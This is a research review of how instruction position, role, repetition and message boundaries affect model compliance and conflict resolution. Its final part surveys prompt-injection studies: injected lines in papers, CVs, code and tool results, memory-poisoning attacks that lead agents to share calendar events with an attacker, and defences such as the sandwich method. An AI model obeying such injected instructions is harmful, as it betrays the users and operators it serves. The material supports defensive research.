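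Two further results suggest that the improvement comes from the second reading itself. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the doubled prompt did not help. The gains from doubling were also larger when the answer options came before the question, so that a model reading the prompt once had to process the options without the question as context.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition helped in 5 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt, which already gives them a second copy. This suggests that repetition helps less when models reason before they answer. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, found that repetition made a GPT model more accurate when the model did not reason, but did not help Claude Haiku.

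Repeating only part of the prompt gave weaker results on older models. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) included the question one, three or five times in reading-comprehension prompts for five models. Accuracy rose by up to 6%, but no improvement was statistically significant. In a side experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024), models judged whether the writer of a post was depressed. Restating the question and the required format at the end of the prompt improved nearly all the models, by 1% to 14%, but made Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo worse.

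These gains in accuracy may not carry over to instruction following. A second copy of the prompt helps when the beginning is hard to interpret without the end, but a rule like "answer in English" is clear without the text that follows it. Repeating such a rule could still help by placing it closer to the reply and reducing how much the surrounding text dilutes it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What moved | How far | What else changed |
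|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | One rule in a file | At most about 3,000 tokens | Very little |
| Zeng and colleagues | Seven constraints | Within a list, or between messages | The order of the other constraints |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | A task and its answer options | Up to most of a long document | Distance from the options to each blank |
| Shin | A rule about method | Between parts of the prompt | Role marker or number of copies |
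| Gupta and colleagues | A format instruction | From one turn to another | Which reply it seems to cover |

The small effect in McMillan's experiment does not contradict the clear one found by Li, Xu and colleagues, because McMillan's rule moved only a short way relative to the length of the session. If the agent has read and written 30,000 tokens since the configuration file, a rule at the bottom of the file is about 30,000 tokens away and one at the top about 33,000, a difference of only 10%. In the experiment of Li, Xu and colleagues, the instruction could be anywhere from right beside a blank to tens of thousands of tokens away.

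The instructions also differed in what they applied to. The task in the United Nations reports concerned particular gaps in the text, so the instruction could be near or far from them. McMillan's rule applied to every function the agent wrote, and no place in the file is close to all of them. Functions that already had the comment may also have served as examples for later ones, wherever the rule was placed. A rule such as "answer in English" is more like McMillan's, because it applies to everything the model writes.

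The position of a standing rule in a short file therefore seems to have little effect on whether a recent model follows it, which fits the view that wording and training matter more. There is less evidence about a standing rule beside a very long document. None of these studies tests that case on a recent model while keeping the role marker the same.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would move one instruction without changing its wording, role marker or number of copies, and the rest of the context would contain no conflicting instructions. The instruction would also have to mean the same thing in every position, so "write every reply in this conversation in English" is better than "answer in English", which might be read as covering only the next answer.

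The amount of text before and after the instruction should vary separately. A simple version has four conditions:

| | 1,000 tokens after | 20,000 tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 tokens before** | A | B |
| **20,000 tokens before** | C | D |

B and C have the same total length, so comparing them shows the effect of moving the instruction from near the start to near the end. In A and C, the instruction is the same distance from the reply, so comparing them shows the effect of lengthening only the text before it.

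Even this design can't separate every cause. Suppose that compliance changes by *a* for each token before the instruction, by *b* for each token after it, and by *c* for each extra token anywhere, because of dilution. With *x* tokens before and *y* after, the total change is

$$ax + by + c(x+y) = (a+c)x + (b+c)y$$

The experiment can measure *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*, and therefore the difference between *a* and *b*, but not the three numbers individually. With an open model, researchers could also change the position IDs without adding any text, which would alter the distances but not dilution.

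The effect of message role needs a separate test, with the same sentence placed early and late under each role. This is possible with some Claude models because Anthropic lets them receive system messages mid-conversation. A test of repetition should compare one early and one late copy of the instruction with two early copies and with two late copies, so that repetition adds the same emphasis in all three cases. It should also include a version with neutral padding, such as the full stops that Leviathan and colleagues used.

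The model's settings and software must also stay the same. McMillan measured 82.0% compliance for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6 with the same file, but Opus 4.7 ran on a later version of Claude Code that turned on adaptive thinking by default. The gap could come from the model, the software or the extra reasoning.

Finally, the test needs several kinds of instruction, because Zeng and colleagues found that order affected some kinds very differently from others. It also needs many replies. If a model follows an instruction about 65% of the time, a researcher needs roughly 1,400 independent replies per position for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Using the same documents and questions in every position would reduce that number. With 300 independent replies per position, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 8 points, so a researcher could easily find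 "no significant effect" even when the difference is large enough to matter to a developer.

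## When two instructions conflict, does the later one win?

In the running example, the developer's instruction to answer in English comes before the document's instruction to answer in French. A model that always followed the latest instruction would wrongly answer in French, though in other conversations the latest instruction is the right one to follow.

### Which instruction ought to win

Suppose a user writes "answer in English" and, two messages later, "answer in French". The user has changed their mind and should get French. Under the October 27, 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, an instruction gives way to "a higher-authority instruction or a later instruction at the same authority". Developer messages rank above user messages, and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

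| "Answer in English" comes first, in | "Answer in French" comes later, in | Correct language |
|---|---|---|
| A user message | A user message | French |
| A developer message | A user message | English |
| A user message | A developer message | French |
| A developer message | A tool result | English |

OpenAI's fuller definition of the rule refers to an instruction "in a later message", so it doesn't cover two contradictory lines in the same message. For conflicts in general, OpenAI wants the model to consider the higher authority and the overall purpose. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) keeps the idea that every instruction has an authority level that settles conflicts.

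In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic ranks itself first, then operators (the developers who build on Claude), then users. It calls this "not a strict hierarchy", partly because users are entitled to some things that operators cannot take away. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information rather than commands, so it should not follow the French line in the document, wherever that line appears.

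A raw count of how often the later instruction wins includes both cases where the model correctly follows an updated instruction and serious errors, such as obeying a line in a document over the developer's earlier message.

### Separating role from order

Because system prompts normally come before user messages, a model that follows the user over the developer may be either ignoring roles or favouring later text. A model that follows the developer may be either respecting that role or favouring earlier text.

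A researcher can separate these by putting one line in a system message and the other in a user message, then varying both which line has the system role and which comes first. The table gives invented percentages of replies in English, assuming every reply is in English or French.

| | English line first | English line second |
|---|---|---|
| English line in the system message | 60% | 90% |
| English line in the user message | 20% | 50% |

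Moving the English line from first to second adds 30 points in both rows, which is the effect of order. Moving it from the user message to the system message adds 40 points in both columns, which is the effect of role. Role and order each favour English in half of the cells, so a model with no language bias would average 50% across the four cells. This model averages 55%, so it has a slight bias towards English.

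The usual test covers only the two cells in which the system message comes first. In those cells, the model follows the system message 60% of the time when it specifies English and 50% when it specifies French, averaging 55%. The role has a 40-point effect, but it would seem to make almost no difference in this test because the user message's later position offsets most of that effect.

A model that followed OpenAI's rule exactly would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom row, so order would have no effect. But if both lines were in user messages, the same model should always follow the second. Real results can be less regular than this table, because order may help a line in one role and hurt it in another.

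### What the usual arrangement found

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 100 writing tasks, combining each task with six pairs of incompatible formatting rules, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one rule in the system message, which came first, and the other in the user message with the task. They also tested each pair with the rules swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

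Their main measure, R1, is the share of replies that obey only the system's rule. R2 is the share that obey only the user's rule, and R3 is the share that obey neither. They also calculated how often the system's rule won among replies that obeyed exactly one:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

If 30% of replies followed the system's rule, 50% followed the user's and 20% followed neither, R1 would be 30% and PAR would be 0.375. The table gives results as percentages for the simpler version of the prompts.

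| Model | Obeys a single rule | R1 in a conflict | R1 with "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 |

The models could follow the rules, but they usually didn't follow the system's rule when the user's contradicted it. Averaged over all versions of the prompts, the rate at which they followed the system's rule ranged from 9.6% to 45.8%.

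The models also preferred some rules to others. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both rules in the user message, averaged over the two orders, and calculated

$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1}-R_{c2}}{R_{c1}+R_{c2}}$$

where the two rates are the shares of replies that obey each rule. A model that wrote in lower case 80% of the time and in capitals 10% of the time would score 0.78 towards lower case. All six models preferred lower case to capitals and longer texts of ten or more sentences to very short ones. Preferences about word count varied, with Qwen2.5-7B favouring short texts and Llama-3.1-8B long ones.

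These preferences can't explain why models followed the system's rule so rarely overall. Each rule was in the system message in half of the prompts, so a model that always followed the same rule from each pair would obey the system's rule half of the time. Unless most replies obeyed neither rule, an R1 of 10% means that the user's rule had another advantage. It came later, had the user role, and was in the same message as the task. This experiment can't show which of these mattered.

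The models could do much better when the prompt stated the priority explicitly. With labelled rules and a system instruction specifying which one took precedence, Llama-3.1-70B's R1 rose from 14.2% to 75.8% and GPT-4o's from 47.0% to 71.4%.

In the version published in 2026, Geng and colleagues also report that claims of authority, expertise or consensus influence models more than system and user roles do. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the prompts made these claims by attributing one rule to a CEO and the other to an intern, one to a paper in *Nature* and the other to a personal blog, or one to a majority of experts and the other to a minority.

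However, the comparison with roles is not quite fair. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) note in *Position, Role or Label?* that the prompts with social framings came in both orders, while the system message always came first. A preference for later messages would therefore have put the system's rule at a disadvantage, but not the CEO's.

Claims of expertise don't always work, either. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), telling a model that its partner had a PhD and 18 years of experience had little effect (p = 0.23). Stating outright that the partner had authority had a larger effect.

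### Swapping the order

All six models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024. Laddha and colleagues studied 14 newer open models, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, and varied position and role separately. They ran the Qwen models both with and without thinking (reasoning before the answer), which made 26 combinations of model and setting.

One study tested 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources gave incompatible instructions, and a program checked which one the reply followed. In one scenario, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note each specified a different way of writing field names. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which was neither first nor last nor highest in rank.

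An experiment by Laddha and colleagues comes close to the two-by-two above. They put an operator's rule either in a real system message or in a user message that labelled it as operator policy. The rule came either before or after a conflicting line from the user, a tool result or a memory note. The table shows how often the model followed the operator's rule, as a percentage of replies that followed one of the two instructions. For gpt-oss, a developer message took the place of the system message.

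| Model | Real role, first | Label only, first | Real role, last | Label only, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no thinking | 9.0 | 25.2 | 50.9 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 54.2 |

For Qwen3-14B, order mattered far more than role. Sending the system message last instead of first raised its success rate by about 42 points in both settings. Putting the rule in the system role worked no better than using a label, and with thinking turned off, it lowered the rule's success rate by about 17 points.

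With gpt-oss-120b, the effect of order depended on the role, so a single figure can't summarize it. The developer message did better when it came last, but the labelled text did worse. The developer message's advantage over the labelled text was slight when the rule came first and 33 points when it came last.

Developers normally send their rules first, so the first column matters most in practice. In a separate experiment with that order, the operator's rule won 6% to 17% of its conflicts on the Qwen 3 models, 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% on the two gpt-oss models. But the gpt-oss models often asked a question instead of acting. If those replies count as losses for the operator, their figures fall to 35% and 51%.

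When the task was to call a tool or write a file, a rule sent first did worse in the real role than as labelled text in all 26 combinations, by 6 to 49 points. Position may explain this, because the chat formats put tool definitions in the system or developer message. A rule in the real role therefore sits beside those definitions, while a labelled rule comes after them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, Laddha and colleagues found no clear penalty for using the real role in any model, and the developer role helped both gpt-oss models.

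They also paired the user's line, the tool result and the memory note with one another, in both orders. The later line won 69% to 89% of the time on Qwen 3, 60% to 81% on Qwen 3.5 and 51% to 58% on gpt-oss. The right answer is not 50%. The user outranks a tool, so an ideal model would always choose the user's line over the tool result, and the later line would win half of those conflicts. The memory note arrives in a user message. If it counts as the user's own words, it should also beat the tool result, and the later of the note and the user's line should always win. With equal numbers of each pair, the ideal rate is

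$$\frac{50\% + 50\% + 100\%}{3} \approx 67\%$$

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the later instruction 67% of the time both with and without thinking, which is the rate the ideal rule would produce. But it chose the user's line over the tool result only 73% of the time without thinking and 65% with it. A model can therefore follow later instructions at the right overall rate and still often obey the wrong source.

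### One message or two

The later line wins more often when the two lines are in separate messages. Laddha and colleagues put the same two lines, one from the user and one from a memory note, either in separate messages or together in the message that contained the task. The first line won 72% to 95% of the time when the lines shared a message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Separating them lowered the first line's win rate from 85% to 26% for Qwen3-14B without thinking, and from 75% to 53% for gpt-oss-120b. The rate dropped in all 26 combinations.

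Distance is an unlikely explanation, because the lines were short and close together in both arrangements. The difference must come from the message markers or from what models have learned about them. A conflicting instruction may look like a change of mind when it comes in a second message, but more like a slip when it is a second line in the same message. OpenAI's remark that GPT-4.1 tends to follow the instruction nearer the end of the prompt may therefore not hold for every arrangement.

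The task's position also affects how often the later line wins. On Qwen3-8B without thinking, the later line won 91% of the time when it came after the task and 69% when both lines came before it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task may read as a correction. If so, part of the apparent recency bias comes from following the latest version of a request, even when its source has no authority to change the request.

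The boundary effect also complicates an earlier attempt to measure the value of the system role. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules. They measured how often a rule in the system message beat one in the user message, then subtracted how often the first rule won when both were in one user message. The difference was +45 points for Gemma-4-31B, +20 for gpt-oss-20b and −29 for Llama-3.1-8B. They call models with clearly negative scores "anti-hierarchy".

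But this comparison changes the message boundary along with the role. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, putting the lines in separate messages lowered the first line's score by 20 to 61 points without any change of role. The boundary alone could therefore explain Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 29 points, even if the model has no tendency to disregard system messages. For gpt-oss-20b, the boundary alone lowered the score by about 20 points. If it had the same effect in the test by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the system role would add about 40 points rather than 20. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only a rough correction.

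### What happens inside the model

A model might disobey the system message because it fails to detect the conflict, or because it detects it but resolves it the wrong way. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), Siqi Zeng investigated this in Llama-3.1-8B, using the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Zeng trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to predict whether the reply would follow the system, the user or neither.

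The probes could distinguish the outcomes early in the model's processing. Conflicts between system and user also produced a different internal pattern from social conflicts, such as those between a majority and a minority. The signs of conflict were clearer in the system–user cases, but the model resolved those cases inconsistently. It consistently followed the side with more status in the social cases, where the signs were weaker.

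A probe that predicts which instruction a model will follow doesn't show that the model represents which one should win, because any model that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. Balp-Straffon and colleagues make this point about their own probe, which predicted Llama-3.1-8B's choice with 97% accuracy just before the reply began. A classifier given only which rules were in conflict, how the prompt phrased them and which rule was the system's reached 80%. The other 17 points came from information in the model's vectors that those features don't capture.

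Both studies then tried steering, which is adding a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it writes. Siqi Zeng found that this strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to favour, whether it came from the system or the user. Even random vectors increased compliance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success by averaging the directions from four probes, each trained on a different conflict. Adding this average raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system's rule from 13% to 53%. They tested it only on the four conflicts used to train the probes, and it failed in two of the eight versions of those conflicts. Still, steering could make the model follow the system message, so the model had not simply lost that message before replying.

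### When more than two instructions conflict

An agent may face three or more incompatible instructions at once, and results for pairs don't determine which of them will win. Laddha and colleagues show this with an example of two imaginary models. Here it is with languages, where each row gives the probability that a model ranks the three instructions in that order:

| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
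|---|---|---|
| English, French, German | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| French, English, German | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| German, French, English | 0.3 | 0 |
| German, English, French | 0 | 0.3 |

In both models, English beats French half of the time, and English and French each beat German 70% of the time, so tests on pairs of instructions couldn't distinguish the models. But when all three instructions are present, English wins most often in Model 1 and French wins most often in Model 2.

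Laddha and colleagues then tested how well position alone could predict which source wins real conflicts among three or five sources. They fitted a forecast to the pairs, using only the order of the lines, and scored it on a scale from 0%, for giving every source an equal chance, to 100%, for knowing how often each source won in each order. It scored 50% to 62% on Qwen 3, 5% to 50% on Qwen 3.5 and 1% to 27% on gpt-oss. Order therefore explains much of the Qwen 3 models' behavior but much less of gpt-oss's.

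### Have training and reasoning reduced the effect of order?

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its ranking of roles. When either line could come first, the later one won only slightly more than half of the time, which fits the idea that such training reduces the effect of order. When the operator's rule came first, gpt-oss-120b followed it about twice as often as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model of similar size run on the same serving software. But the two families also differ in their chat format and the rest of their training, and there are only two gpt-oss models. Laddha and colleagues also found that gpt-oss followed the operator's rule 15 to 30 points less often when realistic text surrounded each instruction.

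The best test of whether hierarchy training makes a model less sensitive to order would compare the same model before and after training, with the instructions in both orders. The published training results don't make this comparison. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024 to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. In 2026, Guo and colleagues released IH-Challenge, a dataset for teaching the ranking by reinforcement learning. According to Laddha and colleagues, training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average over 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, but such an average can rise even if the model remains just as sensitive to order.

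Most hierarchy benchmarks, including *IHEval* (2025) and *IH-Benchmark* (2026), don't vary the order of the conflicting instructions. *IHEval* has 3,538 examples of instructions from system messages, users, earlier conversation and tools, and the best open model it tested resolved 48% of the conflicts correctly. *IH-Benchmark* covers 37 model variants and found that a model that obeys the system over the user may still follow conflicting instructions in tool outputs.

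*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares each conflict with a control that contains only the higher-ranked instruction. This helps distinguish failures caused by the conflict from failures to do the task at all. Models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, perhaps because the difference made the sources easier to tell apart.

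*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) shuffles the order of the instructions. In its 853 tasks, tags in the prompt assign instructions up to 12 levels of privilege. Shuffling prevents order from consistently favoring the higher level, but the overall score doesn't measure how often order decided the result. The best of 13 models scored only 42.7%. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 improved from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort, while two Claude models got worse at low effort and recovered at higher effort.

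Thinking also helped most Qwen models follow stated priorities. When Laddha and colleagues tagged two instructions with priority numbers, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the higher-priority one in 76% of decided replies without thinking and 95% with it. Without such tags, thinking made four of the five Qwen 3 models follow a system rule sent first more often, by up to 13 points, but made five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models follow it less often.

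The effect of thinking varied with the type of conflict. In conflicts among the user's line, the tool result and the memory note, thinking made the later line win less often on 9 of the 12 Qwen models, by at most 10 percentage points. But when only the user's line and the memory note conflicted, in separate messages, thinking made the later one win more often on all seven Qwen 3.5 models. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the later line's share rose from 43% to 64%. This could be an improvement, because the two lines have the same role and the later one may be an update. The thinking and non-thinking runs used different sampling settings, so these differences may not be due to thinking alone.

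At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. A developer who reads only the replies would therefore seldom learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

Laddha and colleagues tested no hosted models, and none of the earlier studies they survey varies position, role and label separately while keeping the text fixed. So no test of this kind has yet measured how much the order of conflicting instructions matters for the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Companies may also add system prompts and processing that outside researchers can't see, so a test through a public interface would measure the whole service rather than the model alone.

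## Can placement alone stop injected instructions?

An attacker who can edit a document chooses where in it to put an instruction. The developer chooses where the document goes in the context and where the trusted instructions go around it. In tests of conflicting instructions, models often followed the later one, but not always, so a developer can't rely on putting a trusted instruction last to defeat injected ones. Those tests also used ordinary instructions rather than text designed to override others.

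### Where in a document an injected line works best

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injected instructions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Models reviewed a paper, screened a CV, reviewed a code change or summarised an email thread, with 100 artificial documents for each task. An attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, passed the candidate, approved the code or put the attacker's link in the summary. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), as a percentage, for Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of injected text in different positions.

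| Task | Near the start | Middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |
| Email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
| Paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CV screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 100 documents, the margin of error on each rate is up to 9.6 points, so the email figures don't clearly differ. The attack always worked in CV screening, so those results can't show whether position matters. Position has a large effect in code review.

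The ASR rose by 32 points when the injected line moved from the top of the file to the middle, but by only 2 when it moved from the middle to the end. Nearness to the reply doesn't explain this well, because in a 10,000-token file each move brings the line about 5,000 tokens closer. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier trusted instructions are less likely to override an injected line that comes later in the document. The line's surroundings also changed with its position. In the email task, for example, the line near the start was in the thread's first sentence, while the one in the middle was inside an attachment.

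In much shorter texts, the top was the attacker's best position, though not clearly so. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) planted instructions in quiz questions that a user then passed to one of two agents, Claude Code or OpenClaw. This stage of the attack succeeded if the agent saved the attacker's rule in its long-term memory. Claude Code saved the rule in 88% of runs with the injected text at the top, 83% with it in the middle and 87% with it at the bottom. OpenClaw saved it in 73%, 67% and 60%, but its results varied so much between conditions that these differences may mean little.

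Developers can't make much use of this, because the attacker picks the position. In the code review test, the attack succeeded 53% of the time even from its worst position, while the model approved 13% of the same kind of code changes when there was no attack. Models newer than Llama-3.1-8B are vulnerable too. The strongest hand-written attack averaged 61% over the four tasks on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B.

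### Injected text that the agent never reads

An agent collects information through a series of tool calls, and an attacker may control only one of the sources. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks that each needed three tool calls. The injected text appeared in the result of one call, and its depth was that call's place in the sequence. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 60% at depth 1 to 20% at depth 2, 10% at depth 3 and 0% at depths 4 and 5.

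This looks like the opposite of the code review result, since later injections did worse. But most of the agents never saw them.

| Depth | Runs that reached the injected text | Successful attacks | Success rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

At depths 4 and 5, the injected text came after the three tool calls the task needed, so an agent that worked efficiently finished without reading it. The attacks' success rate also fell among runs that reached the text, but only seven runs did so at each of depths 2 and 3. Those runs weren't a random sample either, because some tasks led the agent to make more calls than others. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any depth, partly because it called fewer tools.

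Depth also differs from position in a document. When an agent reads a tool result, that result is the newest text in its context, whether it came from the first call or the fifth. Greater depth puts more text before the injected line, but the line is always close to the agent's next action.

Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successful injections came from there. But that experiment injected text equally often at every depth. An attacker who knew about the cleaning would target a later source, and an agent doing longer tasks would still read it.

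### The case for the sandwich defence

The sandwich defence repeats the trusted instruction after the untrusted material. In the running example, the context would contain "answer in English", then the document with its French line, then "answer in English" again.

Much of the evidence on position favours repeating the instruction after the document. The repeated line is the last instruction before the reply, and most of the open models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the later of two conflicting lines. It is also close enough to the reply for local attention layers to reach it. Having two copies reduces dilution, and the early copy still lets the model read the document with the task in mind. The method adds few tokens and works on hosted models whose weights the developer can't change.

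The argument for repeating the user's request is strongest for agents. Otherwise, an attacker's text in a tool result may be the last thing an agent reads before it acts, and this can happen at every step of a long task. Repeating the request after each tool result removes the attacker's advantage of coming last.

But the repeated instruction's tokens can attend to everything before them, including the injected line, so that line could alter the vectors that are supposed to counter it.

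Repeating the task also doesn't specify which requests in the document the model should ignore. If the task is to review and rate a paper, an injected instruction to give a high rating doesn't contradict it, so the model can follow both.

### Almost no effect on long documents

Liu and colleagues compared the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the sandwich defense on their long documents and on three benchmarks with much shorter inputs. The figures are percentages.

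| Test | Input | No defence | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | Long | 100 | 100 |
| CV screening | Long | 100 | 96 |
| Email summary | Long | 97 | 95 |
| Code review | Long | 94 | 92 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Short | 67 | 61 |
| InjecAgent | Short | 61 | 62 |
| AgentDojo | Short | 28 | 28 |

The changes on long documents were all within the margin of error. On real papers, CVs, emails and code changes, the sandwich shifted each rate by at most one percentage point.

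Liu and colleagues say the long-document figures come from Llama-3.1-8B, but the undefended rates match those they report elsewhere for Qwen3-8B, so it isn't certain which model produced them. If both columns come from the same model, the comparison still shows that the sandwich defense did very little.

Length doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the sandwich barely lowered the ASR even when the model received only a paper's abstract (92% without a defence, 90% with the sandwich). A more likely reason is that the model had to give a rating or a verdict anyway, and the injected text only influenced which one. The attacks were also strong enough to succeed almost every time, so the sandwich could have weakened them a little without changing many outcomes.

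### Larger effects in agents

The sandwich has done better in some tests of agents. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) built security tests from three agent benchmarks, AppWorld (personal-assistant tasks), VitaBench (customer-service tasks) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). An attacking model revised each injected text for up to 12 rounds. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) used fixed attacks on two open models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Gemma-4-12B.

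The first three rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Dhouib and colleagues. Each cell gives two percentages, the first without the sandwich and the second with it.

| Benchmark | Model | ASR | Success on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 → 20.8 | 82.5 → 73.6 |
| VitaBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.9 → 24.7 | 96.0 → 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4 → 22.2 | 82.2 → 68.9 |
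| InjecAgent | Nemotron | 26.7 → 7.0 | – |
| AgentDojo | Nemotron | 11.7 → 6.3 | 48.5 → 44.3 |
| AgentDyn | Nemotron | 17.6 → 11.9 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| InjecAgent | Gemma | 1.0 → 0.0 | – |
| AgentDojo | Gemma | 39.5 → 34.1 | 84.5 → 83.5 |
| AgentDyn | Gemma | 53.4 → 56.1 | 61.7 → 60.0 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the sandwich, which repeats the task, cut the ASR by roughly half or more, even though the attacker could revise the text. At least a fifth of the attacks still succeeded, and the agent completed 7 to 13 points less of its ordinary work. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, worked about as well on two of the three benchmarks, with less harm to ordinary work. It lowered the ASR to 25.0% on AppWorld and 20.0% on VitaBench, but did much worse than the sandwich on Terminal-Bench.

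The sandwich's effect seems to depend heavily on the model. It helped Nemotron on every benchmark but helped Gemma only slightly on AgentDojo, and Gemma's ASR rose slightly on AgentDyn. On InjecAgent, Dhouib and colleagues saw the sandwich remove about three quarters of Nemotron's failures, while Liu and colleagues saw no benefit with a different model and attack. A developer can't assume that a result from one system holds for another.

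Scores on benchmarks of harmless tool use sometimes fell sharply. Gemma's score on BFCL, which tests tool calls over several turns, fell from 57.0 to 33.0. Nemotron's score on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, fell from 21.3 to 12.9. An agent halfway through a job may take the repeated request as a new one and start again, but Dhouib and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The largest reduction came from *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which did more than repeat the task. It marked the user's task at the start as the only instruction to follow and added a short reminder of that rule after every tool result. Averaged over five models, the ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which attacks often succeeded. On their full benchmark, the average ASR without the defense was only 19.6%, so the drop would be smaller in general use.

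Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the late reminder without the marking at the start, so we can't tell how much the reminder contributed. The reminder also tells the model to ignore instructions in the tool's output, which a plain repetition of the task doesn't do. In a separate test, wrapping each tool result in labelled markers and adding a warning after it lowered the attack success rate by 32.5 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model which text to distrust.

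### What a late reminder can't undo

Huang and colleagues tested a safety reminder placed before and after the user's message. The reminder told the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's explicit confirmation. They tested it against an attack on calendar events, with three models in each agent.

| How the attack arrived | Claude Code: rule saved | OpenClaw: rule saved |
|---|---|---|
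| Image | 65.6% → 2.2% | 50.0% → 0% |
| PDF | 83.3% → 6.7% | 53.3% → 0% |
| Plain text | 96.7% → 84.4% | 100% → 66.7% |

The reminder was in the same place in all three cases, so its position can't explain why it worked so much better for images and PDFs. Even without the reminder, agents saved the rule less often from these files than from plain text. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because plain text goes straight into the task's context, whereas an agent usually opens an image or a PDF with a tool, which makes the content easier to recognise as outside material. This may also be why the reminder worked better for those files, since a rule about outside sources can only help if the model can tell what came from outside.

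Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect. When the user asked for a new calendar event in a later session, the agent followed the saved rule and shared the event with the attacker in 96.7% of Claude Code runs, with or without the reminder. For OpenClaw, the rate was 97.8% without the reminder and 96.7% with it. By then the instruction came from the agent's own memory, where it may have looked like the user's preference.

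Repeating the user's task is therefore most likely to help against attacks that would pull the agent away from that task, and helps less against attacks that only change how the agent does it. On AppWorld, Wang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they altered an action the agent had to take anyway, such as by changing the amount of a payment request, than when they added a new action. If the model has already mistaken an injected line for the user's own words, repeating the user's task gives it little reason to reject that line.

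### When harmless text weakens a trained defence

Liu and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign 8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. On the three short benchmarks, its attack success rate (ASR) was 0% or 1%. Liu's team then gave the model papers to review and varied only the amount of harmless text around the attack. The ASR was 0% with the abstract alone, 2% with the abstract and two sections, and 78% with the full paper.

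The last figure equals the average over all four tasks, but in their main results Liu and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for full papers. The figures for abstracts and full papers may therefore not measure the same thing. With either number for full papers, a defence that stopped every attack on an abstract failed on most full papers.

Liu and colleagues could not separate two possible causes. Extra text could dilute whatever signal the model uses to resist the attack, or it could change the positions of the trusted and injected instructions and therefore their relative influence.

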